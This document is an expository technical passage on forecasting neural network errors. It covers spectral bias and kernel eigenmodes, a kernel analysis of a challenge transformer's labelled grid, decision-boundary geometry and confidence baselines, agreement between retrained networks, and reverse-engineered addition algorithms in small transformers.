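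*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports that spectral bias also occurs in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though its relation to accuracy is less simple there. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A single measure of a network's overall frequency would therefore be of little use for predicting where it makes mistakes.

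### Why each part has its own speed

Correcting a network's answer on one input changes its weights, which also changes its answers on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′), measures how strongly a correction at *x*′ moves the answer at *x*. It equals the sum, over all weights, of the output's sensitivity to each weight at *x* times its sensitivity to the same weight at *x*′.

Call the network's output minus the correct output the residual, *r*. With squared error and a small step size *η*, each training step changes the residual by

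*r*(*x*) → *r*(*x*) − *η* · average over training inputs *x*′ of *K*(*x*, *x*′) *r*(*x*′).

Very wide networks keep *K* almost constant during training, and researchers call this the kernel regime. A fixed kernel has certain patterns, its eigenfunctions or modes, that the averaging step only rescales. Each mode has an eigenvalue *λ*, the factor by which the averaging multiplies it. If the residual consists of several modes, each step multiplies the amount of each one by 1 − *ηλ*. After *t* small steps the fraction left is approximately

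exp(−*ηλt*).

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that training splits into modes, each learned at its own rate.

Suppose mode A has *λ* = 1 and mode B has *λ* = 0.01. At *ηt* = 100, the fraction of the initial error left in A is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while the fraction left in B is exp(−1), or about 37%. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes *ηt* = 4.6 for A and 460 for B.

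Without looking at the network's answers, we can use this to predict which inputs it will get wrong. Suppose the correct score is A + B, a positive score means "yes", and the network's score starts at 0. At *ηt* = 100 the network computes A + 0.63B, so its answer is wrong exactly when A and B have opposite signs and A is between 63% and 100% of the size of B. For example, if A is 0.8 and B is −1, the correct score is −0.2 but the network's is +0.17.

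Spectral bias is the special case in which the modes are waves and the high-frequency ones have small eigenvalues. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, calculated the eigenvalues for a network with one hidden layer and inputs on a circle. The eigenvalues shrink roughly as 1/*κ*², where *κ* is the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

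Learning time also depends on the amount of nearby data. Basri and colleagues found that it is inversely proportional to the density of training data, so a region with a quarter of the data takes four times as long. In their example, the target is a slow wave plus a fast one, and the data are dense on one side and sparse on the other. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave on the sparse side, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave on the dense side. A forecast based on frequency alone would put many of the errors on the wrong side.

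*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extends the proofs to unevenly spread data in general. There are exceptions, however. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms (the constants that neurons normally add to their inputs) cannot learn certain simple, low-frequency functions at all.

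### How much data each mode needs

The factor exp(−*ηλt*) describes progress only on the training examples. A network trained on few examples can fit all of them perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere, so a forecast for new inputs must also account for the number of training examples.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, among others, derived equations for this in kernel regression, the method that a network in the kernel regime imitates. If nothing else restrains the fit, the method learns on average a share

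*λ* / (*λ* + *τ*)

of each mode. The threshold *τ* takes whatever value makes the shares of all the modes add up to the number of training examples. More data lower *τ*, and the modes become learnable in order of eigenvalue. If *τ* is 0.01, the method has learned 99% of mode A and 50% of mode B.

Using these equations normally requires computing the kernel's modes on the actual data, which takes a lot of computation. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid this for images by approximating the modes with polynomials in the directions along which the images vary. A polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, multiplied by a factor that usually shrinks as its degree rises. A complicated function of directions in which the images barely differ should therefore be learned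 last. They used the data's covariances and a polynomial breakdown of the labels to predict how the error of kernel regression falls with more data on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet.

They say the shortcut works only if the kernel is not too narrow, the data are roughly Gaussian and, for some kernels, the data vary in many directions. The approximation was worse for MNIST than for more complex images, and worse still for tables of numbers. Karkada and colleagues also compared the average error with experiment, not a list of the inputs the network gets wrong. Such a list is possible in principle, because the equations give an expected output for each input.

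### Does the order survive in real networks?

Most practical networks leave the kernel regime. Their internal features change during training, and so does *K*. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, so limits the kernel explanation of spectral bias to some architectures and some situations.

Spectral bias seems to predict the order in which a network learns the parts of a pattern better than the speed at which it learns them. Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons, which did learn features, on one polynomial each and measured how long each polynomial took to learn. The times followed the predicted order, but they grew as 1/√*λ* rather than the 1/*λ* expected from a fixed kernel. For modes A and B, that means the times differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Spectral bias might therefore correctly predict which part of a pattern a network will get wrong longest, even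 when its prediction of the size of the error is far off.

Recent work on particular kinds of network mostly confirms the tendency. *FreIE* (2025) reports it in nearly all the time-series models it tests. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) studies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the function on each connection, and measures the severity of the bias by the gap between the eigenvalues of slow and fast components. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), fast components often remain wrong after the overall error has stopped falling noticeably, so longer training doesn't reliably fix them. It also says that activation functions with kinks weaken the bias. *Natural Spectral Fusion* (2025) mentions that strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the examples, can disrupt the order in which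 components are learned.

For transformers, the most direct evidence comes from *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026). Each input in the task is a short list of examples that follow a hidden linear rule, plus one new case to answer. The training data contain a limited number of rules. A model could work out the rule from the examples, an approach that would also succeed on new rules, or it could memorise the training rules and pick the one that best fits the examples.

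Turnbull and Simon calculated what kernel regression learns as the amount of data increases. It first learns the average of the training rules, then components of low polynomial degree, which together come close to working out the rule properly. It learns the high-degree components last, and these pull each answer towards the nearest training rule. Its error on new rules therefore falls at first, then rises as it learns the components that belong to the memorised answer.

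The high-degree components depend on fine statistical details of the set of training rules. Turnbull and Simon removed those details while keeping the number of rules the same, and the transformers memorised substantially later. This is a successful forecast about networks that learn features, but it covers only when a kind of error appears, not which inputs the networks will get wrong.

### What counts as smooth depends on the encoding

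The kernel's eigenvalues depend on the input encoding. Rahaman and colleagues had already found that fast waves are easier to learn when the inputs lie on a more contorted surface. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) changes the inputs to help a network learn fine detail. A standard network that takes a point's coordinates and outputs a value such as its colour fails to learn this detail, but the same kind of network learns it when the coordinates first pass through sine and cosine waves. *K* then depends only on the difference between two points, and the choice of waves sets how quickly it falls off with distance. Changing the encoding therefore changes which parts of the same picture are hard for the network to learn.

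An encoding can also determine how a network behaves outside the training range, where exp(−*ηλt*) doesn't apply because there are no examples to correct. Periodic patterns are a natural test because a person can continue them indefinitely after seeing a few repeats. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, studied transformers with rotary position encoding, which represents a position by angles of rotation. Such a transformer can continue a sequence that simply repeats, but fails when each repeat is double the last.

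Liu and colleagues also combined two repeating sequences by adding them and keeping the last digit. Adding 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. Transformers did well on the combinations of periods they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped on two sets of unseen combinations. In one set, each period was within the training range and only the combination was new, so larger periods alone do not explain the failure.

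This difficulty didn't arise with the challenge transformer's stripes, because every row was in the training data. The stripes depend on a remainder after division by 8, which suggests a periodic rule, but the network could store an answer for each row without learning any rule. If Casper had left out whole rows, the network would have had no basis for predicting them.

### Why the stripes were easy

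The explanation that follows is a derivation, not a published finding. It applies theorems from two papers to Casper's network, which neither paper studies.

The network receives each integer as a one-hot token, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position marks the integer. The list for 40 is as far from the list for 41 as from the list for 100. The network turns each token into an embedding that starts out random, so it has no information about the order of the integers when training begins.

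Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a precise version of this for small networks that learn addition with wrap-around, as on a clock. If the names of the integers are shuffled and the network is trained again, it learns the shuffled task exactly as well, on average, as the original. They say the result holds broadly, not just for their architecture. For Casper's grid, this means that shuffling the rows and columns would not change the difficulty. A shuffled grid has no curves, so curvature itself cannot have made those labels hard.

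What the kernel can register is whether two pairs have a number in common. Suppose it treats *x* and *y* alike. Then it has the form

*K* = *k* + *a*·[*x* = *x*′] + *a*·[*y* = *y*′] + *b*·[both match],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. There are 113 values of each number. We can split any pattern on the grid into a constant, a part that depends only on *x*, a part that depends only on *y*, and an interaction, which is whatever remains.

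| Part of the pattern | Number of modes | Eigenvalue | If *a* = *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on *x* | 112 | 113*a* + *b* | 114 |
| Depends only on *y* | 112 | 113*a* + *b* | 114 |
| Interaction | 12,544 | *b* | 1 |

The eigenvalues here are sums over all pairs; using averages would divide them all by the same number. An *x*-only pattern has a large eigenvalue because it has the same value at all 113 pairs in a row, so correcting the error on one pair also reduces it on the others. An interaction sums to zero along every row and column, so the corrections shared between pairs cancel, leaving only the effect of training on each pair itself. By the time training on the whole grid has removed 99% of an *x*-only pattern, about 96% of an interaction remains. Training on half the pairs roughly halves the *x*-only pattern's advantage, which is still large.

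All the *x*-only patterns share one eigenvalue, so a smooth slope from row 0 to row 112 is no easier to learn than a different random label for each row. This is why the stripes were not a problem. Much of the boundary pattern, however, is interaction between the two numbers, because where a row changes label depends on both, and some rows change from 0 to 1 while others change from 1 to 0.

The main difficulty with interactions, more than slow learning, is that a kernel of this form can give only an additive score on unseen pairs, however long the training lasts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove this in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*. The proof for two numbers starts from the fact that kernel regression scores a new pair with a weighted sum of *K* between that pair and each training pair. No training pair matches both numbers, so the *b* term never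 appears. The score is therefore a constant, plus a total for the training pairs that share *x*, plus a total for those that share *y*, which is additive in *x* and *y*.

The shares from the learning-curve equations are consistent with this. Casper trained on about 6,385 pairs. The constant and the 224 one-number modes take up about 225, which leaves roughly 6,160 to divide among 12,544 interactions, or 49% each. This 49% is an average over the whole grid and corresponds to the half of the pairs the network has already seen, so it doesn't mean the network should half-learn the boundaries everywhere.

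### How much of the error pattern does this explain?

The kernel argument predicts errors only in rows where the label changes, as does the simple account based on the labelling program. Its match with the errors Goldstein reported is therefore little reason to prefer it to the simple account. But it also explains why the jagged order of the stripes did no harm.

It also predicts too many errors. A rule that uses *x* alone, giving every pair the more common label in its row, gets about 85% of the grid right, by a count from the program. A single additive score can do better, but it must still mislabel at least 600 pairs, nearly 5% of the grid. Moving from one column to another changes such a score in the same direction in every row, so if some rows change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, the score cannot get all of them right. Pairing up the columns and adding the size of the smaller group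 each time gives the minimum of 600. The trained network gets only about 180 pairs wrong in all, and 2.7% of the unseen ones. Unless an additive score's errors fell mostly on training pairs, the network has learned something about the boundaries that a fixed kernel could not have provided.

This fits the reverse-engineered mechanism. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe two additive scores joined by AND, which can represent patterns that a single score cannot. They also found that low values of *y* mostly lower one of those scores and high values mostly raise it. By the end of training, then, the network had learned some of the order that was unavailable to it at the start, presumably because neighbouring columns often have the same labels.

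Mohamadi and colleagues observed this kind of transition in their networks. The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically, so the kernel regime describes an early stage of training. They also prove that a kernel method cannot do well on their task unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of all possible examples. Casper's network trained on half of all pairs, which may be enough to avoid that limit. The theorem also concerns squared error, which can be large even when most predicted labels are right.

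The formula for *K* is also too simple for the real network, which uses one embedding table for both numbers. Training on (70, 40) can therefore affect the answer to (40, 70), which adds modes not listed in the table. An unseen pair can even get a non-additive contribution from its mirror image. The argument about shuffling still holds if *x* and *y* are shuffled in the same way.

Predictions from kernel theory sometimes hold for networks that are not kernels. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested theirs on several image networks, including vision transformers. In one task, the network receives a context and two pictures, and the context determines which picture gives the answer. They left some combinations of pictures out of training. In the hardest version, context alone gave the right answer for two-thirds of the training examples, and the theory predicts that many kernels will rely on this shortcut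 and fail on the missing combinations. The networks did worse than chance on those combinations, but better than chance when fewer were missing. On a task that required adding two values, the networks' answers to unseen combinations were too close to zero, as the theory also predicts. They attribute this to memorisation, in which the model ties part of each training answer to the exact pair of inputs, so that part is missing when the pair is new. They caution that the agreement is qualitative, with no bounds on how far a deep network may depart from the theory.

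Two experiments would test the derivation on the challenge transformer itself, and nobody seems to have published either. The first is to shuffle the integers, train many networks on the shuffled and unshuffled grids, and compare their errors. The average number of errors should not change, and they should still fall in rows where the label changes, even though the shuffled picture has no curves. The second is to give the network *x* and *y* as magnitudes instead of tokens. Neighbouring rows would then have similar inputs, so ordinary spectral bias should apply. The smooth curves should become easier to learn, and errors should appear where the stripes change fastest, such as between rows 73 and 74.

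## What does the shape of the decision boundary say about where errors fall?

If a network has learned its task reasonably well, its decision boundary runs close to the correct one, so most of its errors will be near its own boundary. This is why it usually works fairly well to predict errors on the inputs with the smallest gaps between the two highest scores. A mechanistic forecast has to be more accurate than this simple one.

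### Score gaps and distances

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, scores of 2.1 and 1.4 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 67%. A narrower gap between two classes' scores always lowers this probability, so the gap and the probability rank inputs in the same order.

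A score gap is not a distance, however. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of the predicted class minus that of its rival, and let the gradient ∇*f* list how fast *f* changes with each number in the input. The shortest way to bring *f* down to 0 is to move directly against the gradient, and if the gradient stays the same along the way, the distance to the boundary is

|*f*(*x*)| / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖.

An input with a gap of 0.7 is 7 units from the boundary if the gradient has length 0.1, but only half a unit away if it has length 1.4. If we suspect the network has misplaced its boundary by about one unit, only the nearer input might be misclassified, although the network is equally confident about both.

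Confidence is still the usual baseline for detecting errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, ranked test examples by the probability of the predicted class, which separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. They warned against taking these probabilities at face value, because networks can be very confident when they are wrong. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that more elaborate scores rarely detect failures better than such baselines.

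*ShiftGuard* (2026) provides a rough baseline. Its ten-class image classifier was right on 92.4% of 1,000 pictures, and confidence detected its errors with an AUC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) of about 0.92. Adding a measure of how far each picture's internal features were from familiar ones made detection worse. If the confidence values of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, marking the least confident 7.6% of pictures would catch about 58% of the errors, with a precision of 58%. This estimate is rough because real confidence values are less tidy. By comparison, marking every picture of a cat, the class with the most errors, would have a precision of about 16%.

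*ViLU* (2025) tests ways to detect the errors of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. On standard image datasets, a simple confidence score beat two more complex methods, but predictors that learned from data, including one trained explicitly on CLIP's errors, did better still.

### Confident mistakes

A mechanistic explanation is most useful for predicting errors with a wide score gap, which the baseline ranks as safe. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why image classifiers make such errors. A network represents a picture as many numbers, and its confidence changes when those numbers shift in some directions but hardly at all when they shift in others. A picture can therefore be very unusual in one of these other directions without much effect on the network's confidence.

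Shin and Kim found that measures of how well the classes are separated did not improve error prediction when added to confidence, which already contained that information. A measure of how unusual a picture was for its class in the remaining directions did help, especially where confidence alone predicted errors poorly.

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) reports something similar for language models on phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their individual words. Detectors that used average probabilities sometimes caught no errors, while those that used finer measures of how unexpected the input was under the model caught many more. These measures don't explain how the model reaches a wrong answer, but they show that confidence misses some information that helps predict errors.

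### What a curve costs

There is a simple argument that networks should have trouble with curved boundaries, at least when their inputs are coordinates. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive signal unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, such a network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) prove that the decision boundary of a two-class network of this kind is made entirely of flat pieces.

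Suppose the inputs are points on a plane and the correct boundary is a curve. The curvature *κ* is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a given point. A straight piece of length *h* with both ends on the curve must leave it in between. At a distance *t* from the middle, the curve has bent by about *κt*²/2, so over half the length of the piece it bends by

*κ*(*h*/2)²/2 = *κh*²/8,

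which is the widest gap between the two. The sliver between them is nearly a parabola, and a parabola fills two-thirds of the rectangle around it, so the mislabelled area is

(2/3) · *h* · *κh*²/8 = *κh*³/12.

If the correct boundary has a radius of 10 and a straight piece of the learned boundary has length 4, the piece is off by up to 0.2 and the mislabelled area is 0.53. Shifting the piece so that it crosses the curve twice can reduce the area to *κh*³/32, or 0.2, where *κ* is the curvature of the correct boundary and *h* is the length of the piece. No position reduces the area to zero unless the correct boundary is straight.

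Approximating a curved boundary with more straight pieces quickly reduces the error. A 16-sided polygon drawn inside a circle of radius 10 misses 8.0 of the circle's 314 units of area, while a 32-sided polygon misses 2.0. Errors should therefore form thin slivers along the curved parts of the true boundary, and doubling the number of pieces should reduce their total area to a quarter.

The error also depends on where the network puts its pieces, though. If it placed them as efficiently as possible, with shorter ones where the curve is tighter, a stretch with eight times the curvature would have only twice the error per unit of length. Humayun and colleagues found that networks do adapt to some extent. They trained identical networks on a simple and a convoluted outline from the same picture, and the one trained on the convoluted outline divided the plane into far more linear regions.

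The estimate also assumes that pieces are scarce. Humayun and colleagues counted 8,814 of these pieces, or linear regions, in a single two-dimensional slice through the inputs of a small digit classifier. Probably few of such a network's mistakes come from a shortage of pieces, and more come from a lack of training examples to determine where the pieces should go.

SplineCam computes the decision boundary exactly on a two-dimensional slice of a network's input space. It cuts the slice along the lines where neurons in the first layer switch, works out the linear function in each region, and uses those functions to find where neurons in the next layer switch. It repeats this until it reaches the output. In one slice, a digit classifier had misread a 3 as a 2, and some pictures that SplineCam generated from the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s.

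This suggests a way to forecast errors without labelled test data. If a person can easily tell what a picture on the boundary shows, the boundary is probably in the wrong place, and the network will misread similar pictures just across it. In this example the researchers already knew that the network had misread the 3, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

### How curved are the boundaries of image classifiers?

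A picture with thousands of pixel values gives a boundary thousands of directions in which to bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the bending in two small networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. If *F* is the difference between two classes' scores and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, the curvature in direction *v* is

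*v*ᵀ*Hv* / (‖*v*‖² ‖∇*F*‖).

The decision boundary's curvature was close to zero in most directions. The boundary bent strongly in only a few directions, which were largely the same from one picture to the next.

Fawzi and colleagues then collected 200 of these shared directions and measured how much of the length of a change to a picture lay within them. The share was about 0.6 for an adversarial perturbation, which is a tiny change designed to alter the network's answer, 0.25 for random noise, and 0.1 for the difference between two ordinary pictures. So curvature is closely related to a network's weakness to deliberate tampering, but ordinary pictures differ from each other mainly in directions where the boundary is flat. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) likewise relies on curvature to explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on many pictures.

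The boundary's curvature can also reveal whether someone has tampered with a picture. The boundary tends to bend one way when seen from an ordinary picture and the opposite way when seen from a picture that someone has just pushed across it. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect perturbed pictures with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, a larger image classifier, and to recover the original label 92% of the time. Here the boundary's shape predicted errors successfully, but only those caused by tiny perturbations, and detection became less accurate as the perturbations grew.

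Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures that the networks had classified correctly and searched for mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change to the picture would alter the answer. They followed up to 50 such directions for each picture, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. Being close to the boundary in some direction is therefore normal even for pictures the network gets right, and is weak evidence that it will get a picture wrong.

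Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which includes perturbed pictures in the training data, moved the boundary further away and flattened it. Architecture and test accuracy had much less effect. If networks with quite different error rates have similarly curved boundaries, curvature seems unlikely to predict which ordinary pictures they misclassify.

### A curve on the page can be flat inside the network

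The curvature estimate doesn't apply to the challenge transformer, because that network receives *x* and *y* as tokens, not coordinates. The estimate therefore doesn't answer Casper's question about why the network failed at curved boundaries.

If we place the two one-hot lists end to end, a flat cut through the space of inputs compares an additive score, *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), with a threshold. The functions *f* and *g* can be anything. Step 1 of Casper's program checks whether *x*² < 200√*y*, which is the same as checking whether

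−*x*² + 200√*y* > 0.

Because this score is additive, the curve in the picture is a single flat cut. So are the other curve, 600√*x* − *y*² > 0, and the straight line, 133 − *x* − *y* > 0. Each of the three needs one piece, so the estimate gives no reason to expect more errors along the curves than along the line.

If Casper had given the network the integers as magnitudes, the straight line would still need one piece, the curves would need several, and each change from one stripe to the next would need its own piece. The trained network learned some of the order of the integers, so curvature might matter a little, but we would have to measure it in the network's embeddings, not on the grid.

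Language models also receive numbers as tokens, and their decision boundaries can be ragged. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models a list of labelled points on a plane, written as text, and asked them to classify every point on a 50 × 50 grid. Even when a straight line separated the two classes, every model they tested, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions. More examples raised accuracy but did not make the regions smoother. Reordering the same 32 examples changed the boundary in the one model they used for that test.

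When a model's decision boundary is irregular, errors can form isolated patches far from the correct line, even though each patch is close to the model's own boundary. Retraining a model's embedding or attention layers on similar tasks smoothed its boundary more than retraining its output layer did. This is some evidence that the irregularity starts with how the model represents the points.

For longer answers, the boundary is harder to define. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) place a prompt on the boundary if the model's two most likely replies are equally probable. They estimate how close a prompt is to the boundary by sampling replies and squaring the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two. With 10,000 samples, the error in this squared gap was below 64 about 90% of the time. An error of 64 could make an exact tie look as if one reply were about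 3,000 times as likely as the other. The two replies might also be different wordings of the same correct answer, and then a tie would not indicate how likely the model is to make a mistake. Liang and colleagues use their method to compare models before and after safety training and to study attempts to make a model forget something, but not to locate errors.

### Would a retrained network make the same mistakes?

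In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers several times from different random starting weights. To compare two copies, they sampled 2,500 points on the plane through three CIFAR-10 pictures, counted how often the copies gave the same answer, and averaged the result over 500 planes. Copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, agreed on 80–87% of points, depending on the training method, and copies of a small vision transformer agreed on 70–75%. Most of these points are blends of pictures rather than real photographs, so the figures do not directly measure how often two copies make the same errors.

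Much of a boundary's position evidently depends on the architecture and the data. The rest depends on the random start, and an explanation can predict that part only if it draws on the trained weights. The random start had an especially large effect in networks just wide enough to fit all their training examples. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the boundaries of those networks broke into many small regions that differed between copies trained from different random starts.

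Retraining also provides another baseline. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, conjecture that two networks of the same type, trained separately until they fit their training data perfectly, agree with each other on new inputs about as often as each gives the right answer. Suppose there are two classes, each network is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs, and both are wrong on a fraction *s*. The networks then disagree on 2(*e* − *s*) of inputs. If they agree as often as they are right, they must disagree on *e* of inputs, so

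2(*e* − *s*) = *e*, and *s* = *e*/2.

Marking every input on which the second network disagrees would therefore catch half of the first network's errors with 50% precision. This method requires neither the right answers nor any knowledge of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's fixed-attention network catches a similar share of the challenge transformer's errors, but with 11% precision. Nobody appears to have checked whether a retrained copy would do better on that task. Nakkiran and Bansal caution that their relation describes averages and becomes less accurate on out-of-distribution inputs.

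### Errors that come from the training labels

Nakkiran and Bansal's main experiment concerns a different source of errors, mislabelled training data. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats in the training data as objects. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and handled other animals almost normally, even though the training labels didn't identify which pictures showed cats.

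They propose a general rule for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Within any group of inputs that the same kind of network could learn to tell apart from the rest using the same amount of data, the network's answers on new inputs should occur in about the same proportions as the training labels. The cat result disappeared when they used a plain multilayer perceptron, which cannot reliably distinguish cats from dogs, or when they stopped training before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

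We can therefore make a region forecast before training begins. If we mark all the cats, about 30% of them will be errors, and we will have caught nearly all the errors that the relabelling causes. But we can't tell from the rule which cats will be errors. AlexNet, an older image classifier, is an example of how a network can get a proportion roughly right but still misclassify individual images, even without added noise. In ImageNet, 22.4% of dogs are terriers, and AlexNet labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers. Yet it was wrong about whether a dog was a terrier nearly 9% of the time.

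The score gap may be little help in predicting errors that come from mislabelled training pictures. Somepalli and colleagues found that in wide networks, these pictures lay well inside the regions for their wrong labels. New pictures that resemble them could also be far from the boundary, so the network could be confidently wrong about them.

Nakkiran and Bansal's rule predicts proportions, but a mechanism might also predict which inputs a network will get wrong. They prove the rule, under mild assumptions, for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If deep networks do something comparable, the cats they call objects should be the ones whose internal features are most similar to those of relabelled training cats. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that some such "locality" is involved but leave the details open.

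### Does any of this explain the boundary?

A mechanistic explanation of a decision boundary must identify which parts of the network determine its position, so that changing those parts moves both the boundary and the errors. The flat-piece estimate does this for ReLU networks that take coordinates as input. It attributes a particular kind of error to the limited number of flat pieces, and it would be wrong if adding pieces left those errors unchanged. It doesn't cover token inputs or errors caused by missing data.

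Score gaps, curvature measurements and comparisons between retrained copies only describe the boundary. Nakkiran and Bansal's rule connects errors to their cause in the training data, but it doesn't explain how that cause leads the network to make them.

SplineCam is harder to classify because it derives the boundary from the weights but doesn't explain why a region is in the wrong place. It reproduces every error on the slice it examines, which no other method here can do, but its output is a map of thousands of small regions. A useful mechanistic explanation would be much shorter than that map and would still distinguish errors from correct predictions among inputs with equally wide score gaps. Researchers have begun to make this comparison with circuits in language models.

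## Which reverse-engineered algorithms reveal their own weak inputs?

For a few small networks that do arithmetic, researchers have written down what they take to be the whole algorithm. Anyone can search such an algorithm for inputs on which it fails or nearly fails, without running the network. If the network computes its answers that way, it should have trouble with the same inputs.

### Adding from left to right

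Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it, but the transformer has to write the leading digit of its answer right after reading the equals sign, before any of the lower digits.

Quirke and Barez concluded that the network works out each answer digit separately, in a single step. For a digit in the middle of the answer, its three attention heads deal with three neighbouring columns:

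- One head adds the two digits in the column itself and ignores any carry.
- Another finds whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The remaining head finds whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The 9 matters because a column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. On this account, the MLP then turns each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into an answer digit, though Quirke and Barez did not test this step.

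On questions without carries, mean ablation of the head that adds the column raised the network's loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right digit, so 0 is perfect and 3.7 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5%.

The algorithm uses digits no more than two columns to the right, so it fails when a carry has to travel further. The table shows how this algorithm and a simpler one, which checks only the next column for a carry, compute 445 + 555.

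| Column | Sum of its two digits | Checking one column | Checking two columns | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules predict a wrong answer to this sum. The one-column rule gives 900 and the two-column rule gives 0.

The two rules also imply very different error rates. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. The two-column rule is wrong exactly when two adjacent columns each add up to 9 and the column to their right adds up to 10 or more. The probability of this pattern in any given place is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0045, and a five-digit sum has three places for it, so the rule should fail on 1.35% of random questions. The one-column rule fails when even a single column adds up to 9 with a carry to its right, which should happen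 on 17.4% of questions.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer network. If they measured this on random questions, it fits the two-column rule well and rules out the one-column rule. Quirke and Barez also found a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 = 100, which the one-column rule gets wrong. But the later paper describes the same network as using only the next column's carry, and it gives the network's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901, which is the mistake the one-column rule would make (the two-column rule gives 0001). A list of the network's wrong answers would show which description is right, but neither paper appears to include one.

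### Did the mechanism predict the cascades?

Quirke and Barez write in their introduction that a rare case with high loss "was predicted by analysis" and that experiments then confirmed it. The body of the paper suggests a different order, in which they first listed the sub-tasks that any method of addition must perform, then sorted the training questions by sub-task and plotted the loss for each group. The loss was erratic on questions where a carry must pass through columns of 9s, and high when it must pass through many of them. The account of the three heads comes later and explains this pattern.

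If there was a forecast, it seems to have come from thinking about addition rather than from the mechanism. Someone who had never looked inside the network could have guessed that long cascades would be hard, since they are rare and need the most steps. The closest thing to a forecast from the mechanism is the result from a second one-layer network, which Quirke and Barez trained with a different random start, training procedure and answer format. It also handled simple cases and failed on cascades.

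The size of the loss on cascades is unclear. Quirke and Barez report a final loss below 0.001 for all questions in which a column of 9 receives a carry, compared with 0.021 for questions with no carries. The lower loss on the first group seems to contradict the claimed weakness, but that group mixes easy cases with cascades and makes up only 6% of the training questions, or about four in a batch of 64. Quirke and Barez call the breakdown "not very informative".

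About three-quarters of the reported final loss comes from the tens digit, which cascades can't affect because it depends only on its own column and the units. The network may well do worst on questions with cascades, but something else seems to cause most of its remaining loss.

### Adding a layer

The follow-up work provides better evidence that the mechanism causes the cascade errors. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer network on more cascades. It learned faster, but its final loss was no lower, which suggests that the errors did not come only from a shortage of examples. Adding attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that significantly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each.

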